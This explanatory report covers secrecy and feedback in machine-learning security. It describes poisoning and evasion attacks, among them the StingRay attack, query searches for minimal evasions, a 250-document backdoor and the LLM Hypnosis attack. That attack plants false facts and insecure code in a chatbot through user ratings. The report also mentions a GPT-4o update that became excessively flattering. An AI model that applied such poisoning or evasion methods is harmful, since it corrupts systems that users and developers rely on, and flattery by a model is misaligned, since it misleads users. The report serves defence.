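### What a company could hide

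In *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018) describe attackers by their knowledge of the features, the algorithm and the training examples, and by their "leverage", the features they can change. Suciu and colleagues note that a commercial malware detector might have a publicly known design but private training data from customers' computers. Some of its features might be known, such as the operating-system calls a program makes, and others undisclosed, such as a program's reputation score.

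The company could also hide its parameters, the trusted messages it uses to test new data, and its filter thresholds. The replacement times in the table are rough estimates.

| Possible secret | How an attacker could learn it | Replacing it |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | Research papers, product documents, a guess among a few common methods | Weeks or months |
| Features | The same sources, or a former employee | Months, and good alternatives are scarce |
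| Parameters | Theft, public release, or training a similar model | Every retraining, but the new values resemble the old |
| Training data | Contributing to it, public sources, a break-in | Months or years |
| Trusted test set | An insider or a break-in | Hours or days |
| Filter thresholds | An insider, or noticing which examples get through | Seconds |

Huang and colleagues think designers should assume that the attacker knows the algorithm. A random starting point for training could be a useful secret, but only if it substantially changes the finished model. Different starting points often lead to much the same model.

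They also doubt that features stay secret, because many tasks have standard ones. For example, nearly every simple text classifier counts single words. An attacker can also often approximate a specialised feature with a simpler one.

Secrecy is more realistic for training data, since companies usually have other reasons to protect their users' data. But attackers know which data they supplied, and they can learn a lot about the rest from public sources. The SpamBayes dictionary attacks, for example, used public word lists and required no access to anyone's inbox.

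### Kerckhoffs' principle

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a writer on military codes, argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Huang and colleagues apply this principle to machine learning, arguing that a system's security should not rest on unrealistic expectations of secrecy, because it collapses as soon as the secrets leak. They add that assuming the attacker knows everything can make a designer too pessimistic. When in doubt, Barreno and colleagues prefer to overestimate the attacker.

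Kerckhoffs allowed the key to be secret because it is easy to replace. If a company suspects that a key has been stolen, it can generate a new one in seconds, and the old key cannot decrypt anything encrypted with the new one. To replace a feature set, the company has to find new measurements that distinguish spam from legitimate mail, extract them from its old messages, retrain the filter and test it. The new set would also resemble the old one, because spammers still have to sell something and the words that identify spam do not change much.

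Another difference is that a key with one wrong digit decrypts nothing, while a partly correct guess at a feature set can be enough for an attack. If a company secretly picks 20 of 40 possible features, there are about 138 billion possible sets, so an attacker is very unlikely to guess the exact one. But a random guess of 20 features will include ten of the right ones on average, and poison designed around that guess could still do damage.

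So a company can keep secrets without violating the principle, but it should depend on as few as possible and choose ones it can replace.

### One week of poisoning, with more or less knowledge

Researchers have measured what knowledge is worth to an attacker in the case of the network detector from the boiling-frog experiment. In a shorter version, the attacker has a single training week in which to add traffic before flooding a target. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009), in *Antidote*, evaluated the poisoning techniques, and Huang and colleagues describe three attackers:

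- The uninformed attacker knows nothing about the network's traffic and adds random amounts.
- The locally informed attacker has taken over one entry point to the network and can see how busy the link there is.
- The globally informed attacker knows the traffic on every link, including future traffic. This is impossible in practice, but it shows how bad an attack could get.

The locally informed attacker raised the share of missed floods from 3.67% to 28% by adding an average of 10% to the traffic on the affected links. *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (2008), an earlier paper on the same kind of attack, reports a sixfold increase in the chance of evading detection when the attacker controls one entry point.

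An attacker who can see the traffic on a link can create more of the variation that misleads the detector with the same amount of added traffic. Suppose a link carries either 80 or 120 units, with equal probability. Its average is 100 and its variance, the average squared distance from that average, is 400. An uninformed attacker who adds either 0 or 20 units at random raises the average by 10% and the variance to 500. An informed attacker who adds 20 units only when the link is carrying 120 raises the average by the same 10% but the variance to 900. The informed attacker therefore adds five times as much variance with the same extra traffic.

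Keeping the detector secret would not have denied the attacker this knowledge, because they got it by watching a link they controlled. The network's operator would instead have had to keep them out of the entry point.

The experiment varied only what the attackers knew about the traffic. All of them knew which detection method the operator used, so the results do not show how much the operator would gain by hiding the method.

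### Substitute models

An attacker without inside knowledge can build a substitute model, an imitation of the real one. To attack a spam filter, they could collect their own mail, train a filter on it, and try out poisoned messages until some have the effect they want. Then they send those messages to the company and hope the real filter reacts the same way.

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, studied when poisoning and evasion attacks designed on a substitute model also work on the real one. The two main factors they highlight are the real model's inherent vulnerability and the substitute's complexity. *Transfer-based Adversarial Poisoning Attacks for Online (MIMO-)Deep Receviers* (2024) adds that attacks carry over better when the two models' gradients point in similar directions. A gradient shows which small changes to an input would increase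 a model's error the most. If both models are most sensitive to the same changes, an example designed for one is likely to work on the other.

The company controls only one of the two main factors, the vulnerability of its own model. It cannot stop an attacker from building a good substitute, but choosing a less vulnerable model helps even if everybody learns about the choice.

An attacker's substitute model does not have to be accurate. Sethi, Kantardzic and Ryu (2018), in *'Security Theater'*, tested an attacker who knew the number, type and range of a classifier's features but not its algorithm or training data. The attacker submitted 1,000 test inputs, saw whether the classifier accepted each one, and trained a substitute on the results. Across ten datasets, the real classifier accepted an average of 91.2% of the attack inputs made with the substitutes. The substitutes were often poor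 copies, classifying between 42% and 95% of the original data correctly, but the real classifier accepted 99% of the attack inputs made with the least accurate one.

Results varied with the type of classifier. On a collection of emails, 71% of the inputs got past a simple linear filter, but only 11% got past a decision tree, which sorts messages through a series of yes-or-no questions.

These figures probably overstate the danger. An attack counted as successful if the classifier accepted the input, whether or not it would have worked as spam or as an intrusion. Real attackers have less freedom because their input must still work. For example, malware that writes to a file may break if that instruction is changed to one that reads the file (Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues, 2021, *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain*). The experiment also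 tested evasion rather than poisoning, and the attacker needed the classifier's answers, which a company can restrict.

Suciu and colleagues tested poisoning itself, with an attack called StingRay. Suppose an attacker has written a malicious Android app and wants a detector to accept it. They take harmless apps that already resemble it and copy a few of its less suspicious features into them, so that a careful expert would still label them harmless. They test each altered app on their own model and discard any that lowers its overall accuracy by much. They continue until their model accepts the malicious app, then release the altered apps for the company to collect.

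StingRay worked against four systems, including the Android detector and an image classifier, even when the attacker had incomplete knowledge. But Suciu and colleagues also found that an existing evasion attack became less effective when they limited the attacker's knowledge in more realistic ways. Much earlier research had hidden only the algorithm from the attacker, whereas security companies tend to hide features. Secrecy therefore seems to make some attacks harder, but it did not stop StingRay, which was designed to work with incomplete knowledge.

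### Withholding half of the features

A classifier's decisions also reveal something about its training data, and a stricter classifier can reveal more. Suppose emails have ten yes-or-no features and legitimate mail has all ten. A filter that requires all ten accepts only one in 1,024 random inputs, but any input it accepts matches legitimate mail on every feature. A filter that checks only one feature accepts half of all random inputs, but only one in 512 of those matches on all ten.

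The strict filter is harder to fool, but once an attacker fools it, the company cannot tell the attacks from honest mail. The attacks can then enter the next training set as apparently honest examples, which makes poisoning easier.

Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues (2018), in *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning*, proposed training the working model on a random half of the features and keeping the other half in reserve. Attackers can test the working model as often as they like without learning that the other features matter, because that model does not use them. The researchers compared this design with a model that used all the features, and tested whether the attacks would also have fooled a model trained on the withheld half.

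| Task | Accuracy with all features | Accuracy with half | Attacks accepted by the working model | Attacks accepted by a model of the withheld half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial data | 100% | 100% | 99% | 67% |
| Telling people from bots | 100% | 100% | 99% | 65% |
| Detecting phishing | 93.1% | 89.4% | 99% | 47% |
| Telling a handwritten 0 from an 8 | 97.1% | 95.1% | 99% | 32% |
| Telling a handwritten 1 from a 7 | 99.5% | 94.9% | 99% | 32% |

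Withholding features did nothing to prevent the attacks on the working model, and it lowered accuracy by up to 4.6 percentage points. It is useful instead for detecting attacks and retraining afterwards. A company could run the reserve model on everything the working model accepts and leave out of the training data any input on which the two models disagree. In these tests, that would have caught between a third and two thirds of the attacks.

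Sethi and colleagues argue that this does not directly violate Kerckhoffs' principle, because attackers may know all the features and are misled only about which ones matter. The choice of features is still a secret, but it is more like a key than a hidden feature set is, because the company picks the half at random and can pick again. It cannot do so forever, because once it uses the reserve features to make decisions that outsiders can see, attackers can begin to learn those too.

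Keeping some features in reserve would probably be a weaker defence against an attack like StingRay, which starts from genuine harmless examples. An attacker who alters only a few features of a real app leaves most of the withheld ones at realistic values, even without knowing that they exist.

### Recent attacks that needed little inside knowledge

Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that attackers do not need most of the information a developer might keep secret. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 documents planted a backdoor at all four model sizes, and their design did not depend on the model's parameters. The attacker only needed to get the documents into the training data.

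In *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues altered Windows programs and so corrupted the labels that detectors learn from. They chose the changes to fool antivirus programs, which anyone can run, so a company would have gained little by hiding its detector.

Other results show that public details can help an attacker. The Android attack of Lan and colleagues relied on a folder that the detectors ignored, and an attacker could learn of this gap from published descriptions of the detectors' features. Adding full stops got a tarpit's output past text filters, and that trick is easier to find when anyone can run the filters. Secrecy would have made both tricks harder to discover. But a detector that read the folder would have removed the first weakness for good, even if its features were public, and a filter that did not depend on a full stop would have removed the second.

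### Four hard cases

Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model. If a company adapts one into a spam filter, an attacker can build a substitute filter by adapting the same model to their own mail. Hiding the model's name would not help much, because there are few popular models and the attacker can try each. The company can still keep its own training examples, test set and thresholds secret.

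The source code of SpamBayes and the features of the network detector were public, so outsiders could study both systems in detail. This helped the Berkeley researchers find the dictionary attack, but they also developed a defence against it. A company that hides everything loses this kind of help, so secrecy has a larger drawback than its advocates assume.

A company can cancel a departing employee's passwords within minutes, but it cannot make them forget the features. If 50 people who know the features leave over the years, and each independently has a 1% chance of passing them on, the chance that at least one does is about 40%. The company should therefore plan in advance for the features to leak. After a departure, it should also change its thresholds and replace any test messages that the person could have copied.

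Laws that require explanations can reveal a model's features. American credit law requires lenders to tell rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision. The EU's data-protection law gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic behind certain automated decisions. Suppose a lender uses 40 features and each rejection letter names four. Ten letters could reveal all 40 if none were repeated. In practice it would take more because letters repeat the most common reasons, but the features behind those reasons are probably the ones an attacker most wants to know. The letters would not reveal the exact parameters or the test set.

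A lender should prefer features that applicants cannot easily change, such as repayment records from other banks rather than stated income. Suciu and colleagues note that restrictions on which features an attacker can modify limit how far poisoned examples can shift a model. That limit still applies after the features become public, although attackers can sometimes change a feature indirectly.

### The test set and the thresholds

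The trusted test set is the secret most likely to last. Customers never need to see it, the finished model does not contain it, and a few people can look after it. It is also fairly quick to replace, since one person can check 1,000 new messages in a day.

Keeping the trusted messages secret matters because tests such as RONI (reject on negative impact) judge each new message by its effect on how well the filter classifies them. An attacker who had the trusted messages could adjust each poisoned message until the test accepted it. A company could therefore keep a reviewed pool of 5,000 messages and draw a new test set of 100 from it every week. Someone who had stolen last week's set would then know, on average, only two of this week's messages.

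Even a perfectly secret test set does not make RONI safe. Suciu and colleagues point out that RONI assumes the training set is secret, and that attackers can get past it without breaking that secrecy. Their StingRay attack estimates the damage from each example on the attacker's own data, which works if those data resemble the company's. A private test set therefore protects best when it includes mail that outsiders could not imitate, such as the company's real contract bids.

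Thresholds are the easiest secret to change, and hiding them can force an attacker to send more emails. If a company discards every email longer than 5,000 words, an attacker who knows this can split the 90,000-word Usenet list into 18 emails. An attacker who knows only that the limit is between 500 and 5,000 words would need to keep each email to 500 words to be safe, and would need 180 emails to cover the list once. Including every word in 101 messages, as the original attack did, would then take 18,180 emails instead of 1,818.

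A public limit of 500 words would force the attacker to send just as many emails as the secret limit does, but the company would also discard more long, legitimate emails. The secret limit's advantage lasts only until the attacker learns the number, perhaps by sending emails of different lengths and watching what happens to them.

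## Limiting what an attacker learns from the system and feeds into it

If a system bounces emails over a secret length limit, an attacker can find the limit by sending test emails. An attacker who knows only that it lies between 500 and 5,000 words can send an email of 2,750 words, see whether it bounces, and keep halving the remaining range. This finds the exact limit in at most 13 emails. If the system never bounces emails, the attacker can't learn the limit this way.

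"Feedback" can mean two things. Outgoing feedback is whatever outsiders can see of a system's decisions, such as verdicts, scores and error messages. An attacker can use it to check whether an attempt worked. Incoming feedback is what users supply, such as clicks, junk reports, ratings and conversations, and it may become training data. A company can restrict one without the other. It might hide a spam filter's verdicts but still train the filter on every junk report, or let anyone use a chatbot without training it on their conversations.

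### How much a yes or no reveals

Attackers need little feedback from the system. Sethi and colleagues also tested a simpler method that doesn't involve building a substitute model. The attacker starts with an acceptable input, such as an email from their own inbox, and makes random changes to it. They keep every version the classifier accepts and blend these to make new ones. After 1,000 tries, an average of 97.7% of the resulting inputs got past simple linear classifiers on ten datasets. As before, success meant only that the classifier accepted the input.

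Researchers have also studied how many queries an attacker needs to find the smallest change that will get a blocked input accepted. Lowd and Meek showed that for linear classifiers this number is polynomial in the number of features, which means that it grows like a fixed power of the number of features. If it doubled with each extra feature, the search would soon become impractical. Huang and colleagues describe extending this result to any classifier that divides inputs into two regions, one of which is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it.

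To see why the search can be so short, suppose a fraud detector uses 50 numerical features and the region of payments it blocks is convex. The attacker measures a change by adding up how far each feature has moved. They know that moving one feature by 16 units gets a payment accepted, and want to know whether 8 would be enough. They try 100 payments, each with one feature raised or lowered by 8. If the detector accepts any of them, the attacker tries 4.

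If the detector blocks all 100, convexity means that it also blocks every mixture of them, including every possible change of 8 units or less. The attacker then tries 12 units. In ten rounds, using at most 1,000 queries, the attacker finds the smallest unblocked change to within about 0.02 units without learning the detector's parameters.

For some other ways of measuring the size of a change, Huang and colleagues showed that no efficient search exists. They also list reasons why real attacks may be harder than the theory suggests:

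- Attackers cannot submit a list of feature values. They have to write a real email that produces those values, and some combinations may not correspond to any email.
- A polynomial number can still be too large. A filter that counts 200,000 different words would take at least hundreds of thousands of queries, even if it were linear.

But a real attacker doesn't need the smallest possible change and can stop at the first version that is good enough. The theory can therefore overstate the work involved as well as understate it, so a company should not treat a large theoretical number as a guarantee.

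### Giving away less

The main official advice on this is *Principles for the security of machine learning* (2022), from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. It recommends giving each kind of user only the detail they need. A customer might see a simple classification, while an engineer sees the model's confidence to several decimal places. It also warns about accidental leaks, such as a web page that reveals the picture size the model takes by resizing pictures before uploading them.

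Less detailed answers from a system would hinder some attacks much more than others. Steverson, Mullin and Ahiskali (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness for Machine Learning Cyber Defenses Using Log Data*, trained a program to write fake login records that a detector would score as normal. The program learned from the detector's numerical scores and eventually succeeded against five of six detectors. If the detectors had reported only whether a record set off the alarm, nearly all the early fakes would probably have received the same answer, leaving the program little to learn from. By contrast, the method of Sethi and colleagues used only yes-or-no answers.

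Limiting the number of queries would also have hampered the login attack. By a rough count, the program needed more than 40 million scores, as many as the records the whole network in the experiment produced in five to ten days. But Steverson and colleagues assumed that the attacker either had a copy of the detector or could watch its live scores, and a query limit would not restrict an attacker who had a copy.

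An attack that needs 1,000 queries is harder to stop. If each account may submit 20 a day, an attacker needs 50 days with one account but only one day with 50. The NCSC therefore recommends logging the content and timing of queries and slowing down heavy users. Software can flag unusual patterns for a person to review, and the logs remain useful for investigating an attack that nobody noticed at the time.

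Delaying verdicts adds time to an attack for each round, not for each query. In the fraud example, the attacker can submit all 100 payments in a round at once, so a one-day delay stretches the ten rounds to ten days. The delay is useful if staff review the logs daily, but many services, such as card payments, cannot delay their verdicts.

Companies can hide a spam filter's verdicts more completely. Barreno and colleagues list two common precautions: sending no bounce messages and blocking pictures that load from the sender's server, since a request for a picture shows that somebody opened the email. They add that no company can close every channel, because a spammer can, for instance, open an account on a public email service and send test messages to it.

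Barreno and colleagues also suggest sending attackers false answers. A bank that has identified a fraudster's test payments could report that they all succeeded. Unlike blocking the account, this does not alert the fraudster. The bank has to be very sure that the customer is a fraudster, however, since an honest customer who receives a false confirmation may wrongly believe that they have paid their rent.

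A randomised classifier can give different answers to the same input. Barreno and colleagues expect this to suit only a few situations, because the information is still available and attackers only have to work harder to get it. If a spam filter reverses 10% of its verdicts at random, an attacker can send each test five times and take the majority answer, which will be wrong less than 1% of the time. The attack then takes five times as many queries, but the filter also misfiles a tenth of the company's mail.

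A better version trains several classifiers on random parts of the data and features and combines their predictions. Huang and colleagues cite a spam-filtering experiment by Biggio and others in which this made the filter significantly more robust under attack but did not improve its accuracy under normal conditions. As of 2011, nobody had shown that it increases the number of queries an attacker needs, and Huang and colleagues knew of no proven defence against evasion.

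### Most of this evidence is about evasion

All of these experiments and proofs concern attackers who want to get an input past a finished model. Very little published evidence shows that restricting outgoing feedback prevents poisoning. Several of the best-known poisoning attacks used no feedback. The SpamBayes attackers sent word lists without seeing any verdicts, and the 250-document backdoor did not require the attacker to test the model during training.

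A poisoner can still use feedback to adjust an attack, but needs far less of it. Someone who sends poisoned emails to a filter that retrains every week can check the result with one test message a week, which no reasonable query limit would prevent. Hiding the score would not help either, because the attacker only has to know whether that message arrived. Hiding the verdict completely might help if the attacker has no account inside the company.

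Restricting the feedback an attacker receives can indirectly protect the training data, because attack messages that evade the filter can enter the next training set with the wrong label. If the company uses its logs to identify a group of accounts that are probing the filter, it can exclude everything they sent from training.

### Continuous or batch retraining

The NCSC uses the term "continual learning" for any arrangement in which data collected in operation affect the model's behaviour. It says frequent updates keep a model accurate and give attackers a moving target, but also let possibly untrusted people change its behaviour.

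A company can update the model as each example arrives, or collect examples and retrain in batches. Batches give an attacker less feedback. An attacker who makes one attempt an hour could see the results of 168 attempts a week if the model updates continuously, but only one result a week if it retrains weekly. Khan (2018), in an IBM blog post, recommends training offline for this reason and because it gives the company time to vet the data. The post contains no measurements, and the advantage is smaller against an attacker who can rehearse on a substitute model. The boiling-frog attack succeeded even against a detector that retrained only once a week.

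Batches also help only if somebody uses the extra time to check the data. At 20 seconds per message, checking 7,000 new messages a week would take about 39 hours, a full-time job for one employee. Most companies would have to combine automatic filters with manual checks of a sample.

Retraining less often leaves the model more out of date. With weekly retraining, a new message waits three and a half days on average before the filter learns from it, compared with half a day for daily retraining. A sensible compromise is to update simple, reversible rules, such as a list of confirmed phishing addresses, straight away and to retrain the model in batches.

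*Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) develops mathematical guarantees for models that learn continuously while an attacker adapts to them. Its tests include a simple model that learns to score chatbot replies for helpfulness and correctness. Such guarantees could eventually make continuous learning safer, but this scoring model is much smaller and simpler than a commercial chatbot.

The NCSC advises companies to treat every retrained model as a new one. The model should meet set performance targets before it goes into service, and the company should be able to return to the previous version. If a measurement differs greatly from the last version's, a person should check the update. The company can also run the new model alongside the old one for comparison, or release it to a small group of users first.

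User feedback can be misleading even when every user is honest. Huang and colleagues point out that users notice spam in their inbox and report it, but rarely notice legitimate mail in the spam folder. Suppose a dictionary attack has made the filter misfile a third of legitimate mail, and the company treats every label that nobody corrects as right. The next filter will learn that much of this mail is spam, even if the attacker has stopped. As with unreviewed security alerts, the company should keep unconfirmed labels out of training, and staff should review a random sample of the spam folder.

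Huang and colleagues note that many people with accounts on public email services may be malicious and may mislabel messages on purpose. For example, a spammer can send advertisements to their own accounts and mark them all as legitimate. A company that filters only its employees' mail faces much less risk of this, so it can trust its users' reports more.

### What is documented about Tay

Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that became offensive, is the usual example of users corrupting a system that learns from them. Microsoft released it on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within about a day. The NCSC cites it among systems that learn through unmonitored interaction with users and have suffered from malicious training data.

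Little is publicly known about how Tay learned. Microsoft said that some users had coordinated to exploit a vulnerability in Tay, but did not explain what the vulnerability was. Some of the offensive messages appeared because users told Tay to repeat their words, which involves no learning. Others may have come from phrases that Tay stored in one conversation and reused in another, or from updates to the model itself. Only a model update would clearly be data poisoning in the sense used here.

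The explanations call for different remedies. Weekly retraining would not have stopped Tay from repeating what users had just typed, whereas a check on outgoing messages might have. Tay is good evidence that companies should supervise public chatbots, but weak evidence about how easily users can poison a model through its training data.

### Poisoning a chatbot through its ratings

Current chatbots are a clearer case, because many let users rate replies with a thumbs up or down, and developers use some of these ratings in later training. An attacker who submits ratings has less control than one who plants documents, because the attacker chooses the question and the rating but the model writes the reply.

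*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker may be able to poison a model just by prompting it and rating its answers. The simulated attacker asks the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, then gives a thumbs up when it produces the false one. The random choice matters because training changes a model most when the model is undecided. If the model never produced the false statement, the attacker would have nothing to reward, and if it always did, the reward would change little.

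The models mostly complied with the request. The two open 7-billion-parameter models tested produced the false statement 68% and 47% of the time, and GPT-5 did so 43% of the time. At these rates, an attacker would need fewer than 500 conversations to get 200 poisoned ratings.

In the main experiment, the researchers trained one of the smaller models on 2,000 rated replies, of which 200 were poisoned. The other 1,800 came from a public dataset and stood in for data from honest users. The researchers tried to make the model treat a made-up African animal called a wag as real, repeat false financial news, and write insecure code that skips the check on a website's identity.

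| Planted content | Chosen in two-option questions | Produced in open answers |
|---|---|---|
| Made-up animal | 51% or 65%, depending on the prompt (5% before) | Attack failed |
| False financial news | 81% (34% before) | Attack failed |
| Insecure code | 53% | 60% |

On the two-option questions, a model that guessed at random would choose the false statement half of the time, so a rate of 51% means that the attack replaced correct answers with guesses. The 81% rate for false news, however, shows a preference for false statements, although the model already performed poorly on this task before the attack.

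When the researchers simply asked what a wag was, the model gave its original answer, even with as many as 2,000 of 5,000 ratings poisoned. With 5,000 of 10,000 poisoned, poisoned content appeared in 16% of the answers. An attacker would have to poison an implausibly large share of a real company's ratings to reproduce that result.

The insecure code is the most worrying result, because it appeared in responses to ordinary requests after only 200 poisoned ratings. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it can already do than to teach it a new fact that contradicts what it has learned. The model's score on a general knowledge test hardly changed in any of these experiments, so a company that ran only that test would not have noticed the attack.

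As in the 250-document study, the number of poisoned examples seemed to matter more than their share. With 100 poisoned ratings and 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time. But the ordinary ratings were mostly about other subjects, so they did nothing to correct the false claim. On a popular subject, honest users would probably rate a false claim down.

The attack's effect also depended on the training method. The main results used KTO, which learns from single ratings. With DPO, which learns from pairs of replies in which a person preferred one, the reported effects were only 11% for two-option questions and 5% for open ones. These figures suggest that DPO was much less vulnerable, although Hillel and colleagues call the two methods comparable.

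*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites a proof by Nika and colleagues that an attacker who adds false preferences to a stored dataset may need a great many of them. It also cites a later attack that reverses only a small, carefully chosen set of existing preferences, but this attack requires access to the stored data, which an ordinary user does not have. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) adds that a reversed preference affects the finished model less directly and less predictably than a changed numerical reward would.

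Hillel and colleagues did not test any defences, and they note that commercial systems may have safeguards that outsiders cannot see. They contacted major providers about the problem. The 2022 NCSC principles offer only partial help here, because they leave out reinforcement learning, which developers often use to train models on ratings.

### Defences for ratings

There seem to be no published tests of trust scores, per-user limits or held-back releases against the poisoning of chatbot ratings. The evidence comes from related problems and supports some of these measures more than others.

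A developer could give more weight to ratings from reliable accounts. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) does something similar for software that learns a task from several people's preferences, by learning a trust value for each person along with the task. The value grows for reliable people, shrinks towards zero for careless ones, and can turn negative for people who are consistently wrong, in which case the software reverses their preferences. In a simulation of networks that pay people to run language models, *A Multi-Dimensional Quality Scoring Framework for Decentralized LLM Inference* (2026) found that trust weighting and averages that resist extreme scores worked best against dishonest evaluators.

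These methods need a history for each rater. An account that has rated two replies has almost none, and most chatbot users probably rate rarely. A patient attacker can also earn trust by rating honestly on every subject except one.

*Learning When to Trust in Contextual Social Bandits* (2026) addresses this last problem. It drops the assumption that a person is equally trustworthy on all subjects, and proves that if most of the raters on some subject are hostile, no method of combining the ratings can recover the truth. The learner then needs outside audits, such as an expert checking some of the answers. This applies directly to obscure subjects, because if only the attacker asks about wags, the attacker supplies all the ratings on wags, however small their share of the ratings on all subjects.

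Limits per user make an attack more expensive without ruling it out. An attacker who wants to submit 200 poisoned ratings on one subject needs 40 accounts if each may contribute five ratings to a training round, and 200 accounts if each may rate a subject only once. How much this matters depends on what an account costs the attacker. *Gaming Consensus* (2026) studied the manipulation of Community Notes, the system on the social network X in which users rate one another's fact-checks. In one estimate, maintaining the accounts made up $30 of the total cost of $30.50.

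Community Notes also requires a note to have at least four "helpful" ratings from each of two groups of users who tend to disagree. A developer could similarly refuse to train on a factual claim until users with different rating histories had approved it. *Gaming Consensus* shows that attackers can give accounts the right kind of history, so the rule would make an attack harder but not impossible. A prominent note also attracts more raters, who can vote it down, whereas ratings may have no such correction.

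A simpler check, discarding any rating of a reply that mostly repeats the question, might catch part of the published attack. In the made-up animal and false news experiments, the attacker's question already contained the text that the attacker rewarded. The check would also discard some honest ratings, such as those on proofreading. It might miss the insecure code, because the attacker asked only for a particular setting and the model wrote the rest.

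Holding back releases could help if the developer lists the subjects that received unusually many ratings in the latest batch, prompts the old and new models on them, and has a person review the differences. The comparison should also cover ordinary coding requests, since those showed the strongest effect. A developer could also use robust training. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* proposes a version of DPO that tolerates a limited number of reversed preferences. It notes that earlier research on stored preference data concentrated on accidental errors and largely neglected deliberate attacks.

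Honest ratings can also make a model worse, which is another reason to hold releases back. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model that had made it excessively flattering. The company later said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably helped cause the problem.

### What honest users and the company lose

Restricting outgoing feedback affects honest people as well as attackers. Suppose a filter blocks 10,000 emails a week, 50 of them from genuine customers. If the company stops sending bounce messages, 9,950 spam messages get no reply, but 50 customers think the company is ignoring them. Visible results also help people quickly notice when a system is misbehaving. The NCSC acknowledges this trade-off and recommends a balance that depends on the system.

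An attacker could use appeals both to probe the filter and to poison it. The sender learns from a successful appeal that a message was acceptable, and the appeal may change a label in the training data. Appeals are still worth keeping because they reveal the filter's mistakes. The company can have a person decide each appeal, give the reason in general terms, and limit how many appeals an unverified sender can make. It should keep the corrected labels out of training until someone has checked a sample.

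A developer who discards ratings loses information that may be hard to replace. The developer could instead have another language model judge the replies, since outsiders cannot vote in that process. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) found that replies that took account of users' feedback were better at resolving the users' problems, but that a language model judge tended to prefer replies written without it.

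Delaying training on new data also does more harm in some systems than in others. The manners expected of a chatbot change slowly, so its developer can wait a month for ratings to be checked, but a phishing filter that waited a month would miss most current campaigns. Strict limits on incoming feedback are therefore most justified where data go out of date slowly and anyone can open an account, as with public chatbots, and least justified for a company's internal spam filter, whose users are identifiable employees.
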